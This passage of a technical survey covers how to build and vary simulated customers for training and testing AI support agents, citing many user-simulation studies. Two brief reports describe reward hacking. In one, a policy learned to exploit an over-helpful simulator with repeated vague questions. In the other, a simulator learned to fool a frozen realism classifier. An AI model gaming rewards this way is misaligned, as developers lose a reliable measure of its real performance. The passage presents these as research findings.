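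Traits that often appear together, such as anger and impatience, need separate tests. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of online-shop support, used all eight combinations of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague customers, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate was 58.3% with calm, patient, clear customers and 40.0% with angry, impatient, vague ones. Averaged over the other two traits, vagueness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, impatience by 6 and anger by between 2 and 3. The test had only 20 tasks, so the effect of anger may be chance. The researchers also picked tasks where the persona mattered, so all three effects are probably smaller in general.

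### Willingness to share information

A customer who shares little may write only "I want to return something". The agent must then find out which order and item the customer means and where the refund should go, in as few questions as possible. It can save a question by searching the customer's past orders.

To vary this axis, a developer needs a rule for when the simulated user reveals each fact. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the user reveals a hidden detail only when the agent asks about it. If a question doesn't match any hidden detail, the user deflects briefly without giving hints. If it covers two details, the user reveals both, so an agent can save turns by asking for the order number and the refund method together.

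A policy can learn to exploit a simulated user that is too helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a cooperative simulator that revealed the next part of its hidden instruction whenever the policy asked a vague question, such as whether the user had anything to add. The policy soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user and kept the standard one for testing.

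The safeguard that Shim and colleagues used, in which the simulator supplies missing facts before leaving, would cause a similar problem in training because it would reward the policy for waiting. It helps when measuring the effect of impatience, since every agent gets the same information. A developer who wants the policy to learn to ask should drop the safeguard and check before training that, for each fact the agent cannot look up, some reasonable question would get the simulator to reveal it.

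Simulated users who withhold everything are also unrealistic. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests how well an AI interviewer finds out what somebody wants from software. Its simulated user volunteers no further requirements, so that every interviewer faces the same conditions. To compare this simulated user with people, the researchers replayed the interviewer's words from 33 real interviews (555 interviewer turns) and looked at what it revealed at each point. The shop's population should also include customers who explain everything in the first message, because a policy trained only on reticent customers may ask for an order number it already has.

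### Concerns that users keep to themselves

Some users hold back a concern that determines what they will do. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes disclosure as a ladder, in which a job candidate first shows interest in the job, then gives the real reason for leaving the old one, then the lowest salary they would accept, and only then their personal constraints. In *MedConceal* (2026), simulated patients hide fears, trouble understanding the doctor's explanation, or worries about cost. In some cases they accept a recommendation only after the clinician has addressed the specific concern.

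Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained policies on such users in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*. The agent calls restaurants and couriers for a food-delivery company to persuade them to join a promotion or bonus scheme. Each simulated user has five visible traits (time pressure, courtesy, communication style, cooperativeness and technical familiarity) and a few hidden concerns from a list the researchers wrote with the company's staff. The list for restaurants has 89 concerns. Each concern comes with conditions under which the agent can resolve it, and with mistakes, such as over-promising, that make the user less willing to join. The user accepts only if the agent has resolved enough of the user's concerns. The reward is +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal.

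Hidden concerns made the conversations much more varied than visible traits did. An earlier simulator that had only visible traits produced 8 topics in 500 conversations, and the three most common made up 56.2% of the total. With hidden concerns there were 72 topics, and the top three made up 14.4%. A developer who varies only tone and politeness may therefore get conversations about the same few topics.

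Training against varied users helped only a little on its own. A small model, Qwen3-8B, won acceptance from 26.2% of merchants before training and from 30.5% after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Zhang and colleagues reached 48.5% with the same simulator by using the users' hidden concerns as a training aid. At each step, their program computes what the model would say if it could read the user's concerns, then trains the model to say the same without reading them. It also credits each turn according to how much it changed the user's willingness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 50.8% without this training.

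Most of the gain came from knowing the concerns. In a test on the smaller Qwen3-4B, acceptance reached 38.7% when the model imitated a version of itself that had access to the concerns, and 32.8% when it imitated a much larger model that did not. The gains held with six different simulators, but the trained policies were not tested with real merchants.

A reward for acceptance suits a sales call better than a support chat, since it counts a merchant's refusal as a failure even when the merchant has good reasons to decline. A variant of the policy trained only by imitation got higher marks for initiative than the full version but won fewer acceptances, which the researchers attributed to an overly aggressive style. For the shop, a safer design fixes the correct final state of the database and lets the customer's concern affect only how the conversation reaches it. For instance, a customer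 might hesitate over an exchange because of the return postage. If the agent asks about the hesitation and explains the rule, the customer confirms the exchange, which is the correct outcome.

### Customers who want what the rules forbid

Adversarial customers are best described by what they want, such as a refund after the return period has ended, a refund without returning the goods, or the address on someone else's order. Shim and colleagues came across customer fraud in the marketing research but left it out of their four behaviours. Their users who request something unavailable are a milder case, because they also have a legitimate goal that the agent can complete.

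The rule of task-preserving variation does not apply to an adversarial customer, because the correct outcome is the opposite of what the customer wants. Suppose a developer takes an ordinary refund task, moves the purchase date back so that the return period has passed, and forgets to change the correct database. The program would then reward the policy for granting a forbidden refund. The policy should instead refuse courteously, leave the order unchanged, explain the rule, and offer any permitted alternative.

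Even with the right database, the score can reward a bad policy. An agent that refuses everybody gets full marks with every adversarial customer. Including honest customers penalizes blanket refusal, but the agent can still learn shortcuts. If every simulated customer who has lost a receipt is cheating, the agent will learn to refuse people who have lost receipts. The remedy is to create pairs of customers who behave identically and differ only in a fact that the agent can look up, such as the delivery date. *τ-Rec-Books* guards against blanket answers in a similar way, with some tasks in which the agent must decline to recommend a book and others in which it must recommend one.

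A database check also can't detect rudeness. One way to add courtesy is the reward

r = d · (1 + q) / 2,

where d is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is a courtesy grade between 0 and 1. A forbidden refund scores 0 however politely the agent grants it, a rude but correct refusal scores 0.5, and a courteous one scores 1. The grade should come from someone other than the simulated customer, since an adversarial customer is satisfied only when the agent breaks a rule. For the third customer, who wants someone else's address, the program must also search the agent's messages, because giving out an address leaves the database unchanged.

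### Limiting the number of axes

The number of possible trait combinations grows quickly as traits are added. Ten traits that are either on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of customer, and ten traits with five levels each, as in *AgentWorld*, give almost 10 million. Training can sample combinations at random without covering them all, but even with 1,024 kinds of customer and the 115 shop tasks, 100,000 episodes spread evenly would average less than one per pairing of customer and task.

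A developer can shorten the list of traits by testing the current agent first. Detecting a 5-point drop from a success rate near 50% takes roughly 800 conversations per setting, or seven runs of the 115 tasks. Barres and colleagues paid $0.145 per conversation for the agent and the simulated user together. At that price, testing all 1,024 combinations would cost about $119,000. Testing one ordinary customer and then each trait separately takes 11 settings and costs about $1,300. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) used this design for five traits of the AI agent, starting with all five high and lowering one at a time.

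Testing traits separately would miss interactions like the one between impatience and incomplete messages. Adding all 45 pairs brings the total to 56 settings and about $6,500. The developer can skip pairs that real customers seldom show. Shim and colleagues think impatient customers are unlikely to digress, since someone in a hurry has little reason to chat, yet this was the hardest of their six pairs for GPT-4.1-mini on τ-bench. A developer who chose pairs by difficulty alone would give the system the most practice with a rare kind of customer.

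An axis that doesn't change the success rate may still be worth keeping if it changes the conversation, for example by making the agent apologise in every message. The developer can merge two axes that cause the same mistakes. The list still contains only traits they thought of, so some researchers have begun to let a program search for axes as well.

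## Making simulators act out the differences

However the axes are chosen, they only produce a description of the user, and the simulator still has to act on it. If a customer described as impatient calmly answers nine questions, the policy gets the same practice as it would with a patient one. Developers have several ways to turn the description into behaviour, all of which can fail.

### Persona prompts and turn-by-turn rules

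The simplest method is to write the trait into the simulator's instructions. A one-line persona such as "you are an angry customer" doesn't specify how anger sounds or how long it lasts, so both depend on the language model. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) replaces the one-line persona with 23 settings. These are six facts about the person, such as age and device, twelve behavioural traits on a scale from 0 to 1, and five emotions. To create a customer, the program starts with a named profile, such as "budget-conscious", and adds a little random noise to each trait. It then converts each number to low (under 0.35), medium or high (0.70 and over) and inserts a prepared sentence for that level. For low assertiveness, the sentence is "Passive, apologetic, asks permission, hesitant."

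Adding more noise makes customers' opening messages less repetitive but moves more traits away from their intended levels. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 12.4% of opening messages were near-duplicates. With 0.15, only 0.4% were, but 31.8% of traits ended up at the wrong level. The researchers chose 0.08, which gave 3.1% near-duplicates and 14.7% changed levels. Even at 0.08, a customer whose profile sets patience at 0.30 comes out as "medium" about 27% of the time.

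The customer profiles affect how often agents succeed. Across 49,331 conversations, agents achieved the user's goal in 51.2% of those with budget-conscious customers and 67.0% of those with the easiest profile. It isn't clear whether the simulated customers behave like real budget-conscious people, because Khedar and colleagues had not yet asked people to judge the messages. The customers' emotions also stay fixed for the whole conversation, so a bad agent can't make a calm customer angry.

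Rules that apply at every turn can fix this last problem. *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* uses one language model to play the user, a second to track the task, and a third to set the attributes of each message based on the task's progress and the persona. Shim and colleagues applied a similar principle to their impatient users, whose chance of getting angry rose with each disappointment. In the shop, a program could give each customer a patience counter that starts at three and drops by one whenever the agent asks for something it could have looked up. The language model would only put the customer's reaction into words. The developer knows exactly what such a trait does, but the customer reacts only to events that the rules cover.

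### Different models, and a model for each trait

A developer can also change the language model that plays the customer. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had six models play τ-bench customers without any instructions about manner, always with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Messages averaged 122 characters with GPT-4o and 494 with GPT-5-mini. The word "please" occurred in 19% of Claude 3 Sonnet's messages and 69% of GPT-5-mini's. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 50.9% to 77.2%, depending on which model played the customer.

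Mixing models therefore produces variety with little work and makes it harder for a policy to overfit to one model's phrasing. But the developer doesn't control the variety, and all six models were cooperative by default, so the mixture could easily include no impatient customers. The Verbalized Sampling technique gets more variety from one model by asking it for several possible messages and a probability for each.

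Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2024), in *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants*, trained a separate simulator for each trait. Their users were people following a recipe with a voice assistant, and the eight traits included verbosity, fluency and tolerance of the assistant's mistakes. The researchers based the training dialogues on 3,600 real conversations. Each simulator was the same language model with a small set of additional weights for one trait at a low, neutral or high level. To create a user with several traits, they combined the simulators each time they generated a word:

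P(w) = λ₁ · P₁(w) + λ₂ · P₂(w) + …

Here Pᵢ(w) is the probability the simulator for trait *i* assigns to the next word *w*, and the weights λ set how much each trait counts. The developer can add a trait without retraining the other simulators, and doesn't need examples of people who have all the traits.

The weighted average can dilute the traits. Suppose a customer has typed "return bottle". The terse simulator gives a 70% chance that the message ends there, and the simulator for a talkative mood gives 10%. With equal weights the chance is 40%, so the combined simulator is less terse than the terse one.

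For single traits, the separate simulators matched extreme users better than one simulator trained on all the traits. Their distance from the message lengths in the reference dialogues, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.17 for terse users and 0.12 for verbose ones, compared with 0.72 and 2.10 for the joint simulator. The joint simulator was closer only for ordinary users, at 0.12 against 0.26. A model that learns from everyone at once tends towards the average user, which makes it harder to simulate a diverse population.

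### Models trained on what users wrote

The prompted simulators all start from models trained to be helpful assistants, so they write complete, well-organised messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulators. They instead trained models called UserLMs to write the user's side of a conversation. When a UserLM played the user in conversations about coding and mathematics, GPT-4o's performance fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

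The researchers attribute this drop to the simulated users being more realistic. Their other tests also found that UserLMs behave more like humans than earlier simulators do. But the drop alone is weak evidence of realism, because fine-tuned user models often leave out part of the request, which could also cause a drop. These models reflect the variety of users in their training data, but the developer has no direct way to ask for a particular kind of user, such as an impatient one.

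### Exaggerated traits

Prompted simulators tend to overdo the trait they are given, which Zhu and colleagues call Directive Amplification. When told the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." With τ-bench's original instructions about behaviour, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters and its rate of frustration words was 16.7%. Without those instructions, the figures were 514 characters and 2.1%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (1.2% with them and 0.9% without). The same persona can therefore produce a very different customer on a different model.

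Removing the instructions about behaviour raised the agent's success rate on the shop tasks with all six models, from 61.4% to 68.4% on average. The largest gain, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o, which had hardly overacted, so overacting can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had used GPT-4o to separate the behavioural instructions from the task, and this step may have made some tasks easier.

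People are also less consistent than a persona suggests. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a profile of each user from a real conversation, covering traits such as familiarity with computers. A language model then scored how well conversations fitted the profiles. Simulators prompted with the profiles scored 0.90, while the original conversations scored 0.72. A developer who rewrites a prompt until the simulator matches its persona perfectly is probably making it less like real users.

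Zhu and colleagues describe each user with commands and examples instead of adjectives. One command tells the simulator to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and comes with messages in which a real user did so, to show how strong the behaviour should be. The researchers extracted 7,275 such profiles from WildChat. A language model then compared 600 simulated conversations with the real ones on five aspects, and the share of matches rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles. The average for the other four aspects rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, so on those aspects most simulated users still didn't match the person they imitated.

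### Settings that respond unevenly

Even when a setting has a strong effect, equal steps in the setting may not produce equal steps in behaviour. Zhang, Ling and colleagues built simulated sellers with seven adjustable personality dimensions and measured how each one affected various features of the conversation (*From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, ICML 2026). The effect was large (a difference in averages of more than 0.8 standard deviations) in 41% of the pairs of dimension and feature, but only 19% showed a strong linear correlation.

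Suppose a developer sets patience at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the simulated customers put up with 2, 2, 3, 8 and 9 questions on average. If the developer uses the five settings equally often, three fifths of the customers leave after two or three questions and nobody leaves after five. The developer should first measure how many questions customers tolerate at each setting, then choose settings by the behaviour they produce. The results may differ for another model or trait.

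The same researchers also wrote ten adversarial archetypes to provoke five kinds of failure in agents. A plain agent failed with 61% of these personas, and one prompted to reason step by step failed with 50%. Agents that kept an explicit record of their beliefs about the conversation reached the goal 75% to 77% of the time. The archetypes therefore distinguished the agent designs well, which does not require the simulator to respond smoothly to each setting.

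### Traits that appear in speech but not in choices

A simulator can sound like the person described and still make choices that person wouldn't make. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these choices with 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Each task gives the model a profile with hundreds of attributes and an everyday errand that doesn't mention the trait being tested. A model playing a vegan might fill in a questionnaire about dishes, chat with an assistant that keeps suggesting salmon, or order dinner on a website or in a desktop app. A program does about four fifths of the checks by inspecting the result, such as the ingredients of the dishes ordered.

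The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. The weakest model passed 50.5%. Models sometimes passed a scenario in one form and failed it in another. Of the 140 single-trait scenarios available in all four forms, Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% in each form but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, passed 85.7% as questionnaires but only 37.9% in all four. Part of this inconsistency is chance, since a model that repeats the same chat task often gets a different result.

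The median model kept to its food preferences in 81.2% of the questionnaire tasks but only 49.3% of the chat tasks, where the assistant tried to talk it out of them. The same could happen in the shop, where the agent also makes suggestions. If a simulated customer who is supposed to be thrifty accepts a more expensive lamp as soon as the agent offers one, the policy learns that thrifty people are easy to persuade. Some models also showed abilities that their persona should lack, as when a simulated primary-school pupil solved a problem with formal algebra. In the shop, a customer who is supposed to be confused might always know where to find the order number.

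Simulators have more trouble maintaining several traits at once. GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of the tasks that tested one trait and 45.7% of those that tested several, typically three. Three independent traits that each held 74.4% of the time would all hold only about 41% of the time (0.744³), so the lower pass rate doesn't show that traits interfere with one another. Still, a developer who specifies ten traits should expect few simulated customers to display all ten. Stating the important traits as direct instructions, instead of listing them among hundreds of attributes, would probably help, but the simulator might exaggerate them.

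### Drifting off the task

A simulated customer must still ask for the right thing. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave simulators 2,000 descriptions of what a user wanted, each with one to seven details to convey. They counted a conversation as valid if the simulator conveyed at least 80% of the details, ended the conversation explicitly, avoided gross errors such as copying out the description, and was judged human by at least one of three automatic detectors.

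| Simulator | Details conveyed (%) | Passed as human (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 85.8 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B, fine-tuned | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

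Prompted assistants conveyed most of the details but hardly ever passed as human. Fine-tuned models passed far more often but wandered off topic or stopped early. UserLM-8B conveyed none of the details in 31.2% of its messages, compared with 6.9% for real users. A simulated customer like this might leave the shop's chat before saying where the refund should go, and the policy would then score 0.

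UserLM-2.0 starts as a fine-tuned user model and then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = quality · (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 or 1, so a gross error cancels the rest of the reward. Coverage is the share of details the simulated user conveys. Termination rewards ending the conversation once all the details have been conveyed and penalises ending it earlier. Naturalness is 1 if a separate classifier judges that a real person wrote the user's messages. The researchers retrained this classifier every 25 steps, because a simulator trained against a frozen one learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns.

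The result is better but still limited. When UserLM-2.0 had seven details to convey, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid. On the strictest test, it was less natural than the same model before reinforcement learning. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human, compared with 25.3% for the earlier model. UserLM-2.0 was also trained and tested on plain chats without tools or a database. These results don't show whether fine-tuned or role-played users produce better assistants.

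Giving a simulated user a realistic manner can also damage the task. Zhu and colleagues compared τ-bench conversations that succeeded without a persona but failed with one. In one, a customer who wanted two reservations canceled was so terse that the agent canceled four. In another, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without canceling, but the hesitant persona agreed to cancel at the first offer. In a third, the customer opened with "GIMME A REFUND PLS", which the agent took as a request to cancel. The second failure is clearly the simulator's fault, and training on it would penalise the agent for doing what the customer asked. The third might be useful practice, because real customers write like that and the agent could have asked what they meant.

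### Customers who know the ending

To fine-tune a model to simulate an impatient customer, a developer needs labeled training conversations. Usually a language model labels each finished conversation, and the simulator then learns to write the user's messages given the label. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that such a label contains information about the future, because it describes how the conversation went, which depended partly on the agent. They call the resulting error look-ahead bias.

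Their example is a conversation with one exchange. A user makes a vague request, the agent recommends item 0 or item 1, and the user buys it or leaves. Real users buy item 1 80% of the time and item 0 20% of the time. The agent in the old conversations recommended each item half the time, so the share of users who bought was

0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5.

Suppose the label records whether the user bought. Every conversation labeled "bought" ended in a purchase, so the simulator learns that a user with this label buys whatever the agent recommends, and a user with the other label never buys. The developer then tests a new agent that always recommends item 1, and gives each label to half of the simulated users, as in the old data. The agent sells to 50% of them, although it would sell to 80% of real users. An agent that always recommends item 0 would also sell to 50% of simulated users, although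 it would sell to only 20% of real ones.

In reinforcement learning, both recommendations would earn the same average reward, so the policy could not learn that item 1 is better. The shop has the same problem if the label is "frustrated customer". Some customers in the logs were frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful, but a simulator with this label will be frustrated even with an agent that does everything right.

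Tennenholtz and colleagues studied the effect with shopping assistants for footwear, each with its own style. They trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message and 11.9% showed negative sentiment. The simulator trained on labels for whole conversations wrote 25.4 words per message, with negative sentiment at 26.8%.

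The remedy is to give the simulator only what a person could know or feel at that point. One way is to fix two things before the conversation starts, the user's initial state s₀ and a profile *c* that says how the user reacts to events. At each turn the simulator first updates the state and then writes the message:

sₜ ∼ P(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, c), then uₜ ∼ P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, sₜ),

where hₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to the agent's last reply. A shop customer might start calm, with a profile that says repeated questions are annoying. This customer stays calm with a good agent and gets angry with a bad one. The developer can no longer order a customer who is certain to end up angry, only one who angers easily.

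For fine-tuning, the researchers had a language model label the user's mood and aims at each turn from the conversation up to that point. With the terse assistant, a simulator trained on these labels wrote 14.1 words per message and showed negative sentiment 18.2% of the time, much closer to real users. When the simulator was also given the assistant's written instructions, the figures were 11.8 words and 12.2%. Adding the instructions is hard to use in training because the policy's weights change while its instructions stay the same.

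### Checks before training

Before training begins, the shop's developer can use a frozen agent to test whether each trait changes behaviour. The developer keeps the task and the other traits fixed, runs perhaps 30 conversations with the trait set low and 30 with it set high, and measures the behaviour the trait should govern, such as how many questions an impatient customer answers before leaving. A second batch of 30 at the low setting shows how much two batches differ by chance. At least one test should also require the simulated customer to make a choice, such as whether a thrifty customer accepts a more expensive replacement when the agent recommends it.

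Simulated users with the same trait should then talk to both a good agent and a deliberately bad one. Easily angered customers should end up angry more often with the bad agent. If both agents leave the same share of customers angry, the trait determines the outcome regardless of how the agent behaves.

To judge the size of the effect, the developer can simulate customers at five levels of the trait and compare them with the real users studied earlier. If those users gave up after two to nine questions, the simulated customers should cover that range and go little beyond it. Simulated customers who leave after the first question, or describe their own sobbing, are exaggerated. The developer should repeat this check whenever the model that plays the customer changes.

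The easiest way to check whether a simulator preserves the task is to run it with an agent that has the correct steps in its instructions. Most of the remaining failures are then the simulator's, and the developer can read those conversations for missing facts, invented facts, changed requests and early exits. Even 60 conversations without a failure leave some doubt, because a simulator that breaks 5% of its tasks would produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

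Some broken conversations will still turn up in training, and discarding them is better than scoring them 0. But discarding can change the population. If the program throws out 40% of the conversations with terse customers and 10% of those with chatty ones, an even split becomes 40% terse and 60% chatty. The program should therefore replace each discarded conversation with another from the same kind of customer.

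## Choosing a population that covers real users

A developer who can make simulated customers impatient, vague or confused still has to decide how many of each to train with. In the notation of domain randomization, this means choosing ν, the probability of drawing each setting. The developer can copy the mix of customers in the shop's logs, spread the simulated customers as widely as possible, or include one customer for each treatment the agent has to learn, but each method leaves out some customers.

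### Matching the logs

Training maximises the average score over the simulated population. If that population has the same mix as the shop's real customers, training increases the share of real customers the agent serves well, which is probably what the shop wants.

This approach works badly for rare kinds of customers. If 1% of customers are of some unusual kind, a population of 100 drawn at random from the logs has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Even when they are included, an agent that fails all of them loses only about one point out of 100 on its average score, so training does little to correct the failure. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) tested a customer service agent only on requests from the least frequent 20% in real conversations, such as questions about niche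 fee rules, to find weaknesses that an average over ordinary customers would hide.

Combinations of traits are harder to copy than single traits. *MatrAIx* (2026), a system that tests websites and apps with simulated people, distinguishes marginal fidelity, where each trait is as common as in the real population, from joint fidelity, where each combination of traits is also as common. Suppose 20% of the shop's customers are new to online shopping, 20% can't find their order number, and 15% have both traits. If the developer draws the two traits independently, each will have the right frequency, but only 4% of the simulated customers will have both (0.2 · 0.2). Drawing whole customers from the logs avoids this error because it keeps each customer's traits together.

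No sampling method can recover people who aren't in the logs. Some customers phone instead, leave when the chat window opens, or write in a language the shop doesn't support. Others will arrive only after the shop changes, for example when it starts selling furniture. The developer can find some of these missing people through phone transcripts and complaints, and recruit others to try the chat. The logs also record only how customers talked to the old agent. If it understood only keywords, many customers will have learned to type keywords, and a new agent trained on a population copied from these logs will learn to expect them.

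### Spreading out

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) aim for support coverage, meaning that the population should include every plausible combination of traits, however rare. They argue that matching the average population is the wrong goal for stress tests because rare users often cause the worst failures.

Their method optimises a program that writes personas from a short description of a setting and two or three axes of variation. For elderly residents of a Japanese village in 2010, the axes were community cohesion, technology adoption and adherence to tradition. The program first chooses positions on the axes for all the personas together, then expands each persona separately into a full description. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, plays each persona and answers a questionnaire on a five-point scale. The average answer for each axis gives the persona's measured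 position on it.

Six measures show how well the personas fill the space. To measure coverage, the researchers scatter 10,000 random points and calculate the share that lie within a set distance of at least one persona. They choose the distance so that an evenly spread population of the same size would cover 99% of the space. The other measures include the volume the population encloses, the average distance between personas, and the size of the largest empty region. Using several measures prevents a population from scoring well on one while filling the space poorly. For example, a few extreme personas can enclose a large volume and leave the middle empty.

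AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly edit a program and keeps the best-scoring versions, then improved the generator over 500 rounds. The researchers used 40 questionnaires for the search and kept 10 for testing. On the test questionnaires, 25 personas from the best generator covered 82% of the space. A sample from Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US demographic statistics, covered 73%, and personas from a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten for diversity covered 65%.

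Spreading the personas out also made them more like real people. Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas with 1,000 real answers to a standard personality test that they had not used in the search. The evolved personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, compared with 51.5% for the demographic ones, and only 2% of the evolved personas fell outside the human range. They also matched the proportions of human answers better, with a KL divergence of 0.99 compared with 3.00 (0 means identical distributions). Language models tend to make every persona agreeable, and a program that favors extremes partly cancels this bias.

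All of these figures describe questionnaire answers, and simulators are less faithful to their personas in chats, as Huang and colleagues' tests of food preferences showed. The evaluation of these personas also covered some open-ended text, including a scene after a car crash. Personas from the simpler methods stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while the evolved ones showed frustration and coped in a range of ways. But the researchers did not train any agent with these populations.

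A wide spread of simulated users also gives the agent wrong expectations about real ones. Suppose 3% of real customers doubt everything the agent tells them, but 25% of the simulated ones do. The agent may learn to back up every statement with order records, which wastes most customers' time. An adaptive policy would in principle wait for signs of doubt, but early in a conversation it has little evidence and must rely on what was common in training. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a developer can always re-sample a wide population to match any desired mix. But the developer has to know the mix, and nobody knows how common the kinds of customers missing from the logs are.

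### One customer for each best response

Varying customers along an axis such as adherence to tradition adds nothing if the agent should treat them all alike. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and it chooses training partners by how the agent should respond to them. A best response to a partner is a policy that does as well with that partner as any policy can. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. The aim is to train the agent with one partner for each policy in the minimum coverage set.

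The idea is easier to see with made-up success rates for four customers and three ways of handling them, in percent:

| Customer | Ask for everything at once | Ask one thing at a time | Look up the order first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Has lost the order number | 40 | 50 | 85 |
| Doesn't know the terms | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Has every detail ready | 95 | 60 | 85 |

The agent should look up the order for both the hurried customer and the one who has lost the order number, so the minimum set needs only one of them. The set covers three treatments, so it needs three training customers.

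Listing every possible partner is impossible, so Rahman and colleagues train a fixed number of partners and responses together, in pairs. Let R(*j*, *i*) be the average reward when response *j* meets partner *i*, and let *m* be a small margin. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, maximises the total reward of the matched pairs under two conditions for every *i* and every other *j*:

R(*i*, *i*) ≥ R(*j*, *i*) + *m* and R(*i*, *i*) ≥ R(*i*, *j*) + *m*.

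The first condition means that no other response does as well with partner *i* as response *i* does, and the second means that response *i* does better with partner *i* than with any other partner. Together they prevent duplicates.

Earlier methods searched for partners who were incompatible with one another's responses, and these methods can overlook partners who are only somewhat different. In one test game, two players each walk to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 points if they meet at corner A or B, 8 if they meet at C or D, and 6 if one goes to A or B and the other to C or D. The earlier methods failed to find all four meeting places because a player who heads for A does fairly well with a partner at C. L-BRDiv found all four. In a game with six possible orders for collecting objects, it found five in three of four runs and four in the other, more than the other methods did. The agents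 it trained did better with unfamiliar partners in three of the four games and about equally well in the fourth. These partners were simple scripted programs, such as one that always walks to the nearest corner.

The customer in the table who doesn't know the terms is in the same position as the partner at corner C. An agent that looks up every order first still succeeds with this customer 60% of the time. A developer who keeps only the customers the current agent fails with completely would drop this one, so the agent would never learn to ask one thing at a time.

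Customers who need the same treatment can still be worth including separately. Suppose a hurried customer writes "refund asap", another writes "no idea what number you mean", and both need the agent to look up their order. An agent trained with only the first may learn to look up orders when messages are curt, and fail to do so for the second. Training with both gives it practice in recognising when a lookup is needed. The theory doesn't address this problem because it assumes that the agent can identify its partner accurately.

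Taken literally, the definition also fails in conversation. A policy that reads the customer's opening message and then chooses the right treatment could be the best response to all four customers. The minimum set would then have one member, so the agent would train with only one customer and have no reason to learn the other treatments. This problem does not arise in the researchers' games, where the only useful clue about a partner is the reward at the end of each round. For the shop, it is safer to compare simple, fixed treatments, as in the table.

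Filling in such a table for 20 candidate customers and five versions of the agent would take 11,500 conversations over the 115 shop tasks. At the $0.145 per conversation that Barres and colleagues paid, that is about $1,700. With 115 conversations in each cell, only differences of roughly 13 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance, so borderline candidates should stay in the population. The method also can't find a treatment that nobody thought to try.

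### Describing customers by what they do

Many collections of personas describe people by age, sex, education and income, but evidence from online shopping suggests that past behaviour is more useful. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli et al., 2026), from Amazon, tried to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of something to different groups of real users and compares the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 935 customers in turn, looked at both versions, and rated each from 1 to 10. The study checked whether the version with the higher average rating had also won with real users, in 20 tests that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions.

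| Description given to the model | Click tests predicted correctly | Subscription tests predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile, including shopping behaviour | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| The same profiles, demographics only | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| One generic shopper | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| No persona | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The first two rows differ by only two tests for clicks, which could easily be chance, but by ten for subscriptions, where demographic descriptions did worse than no description. The comparison is somewhat unfair to demographics, because a language model guessed each person's age, income and education from their shopping history. The second row might improve with accurate demographics.

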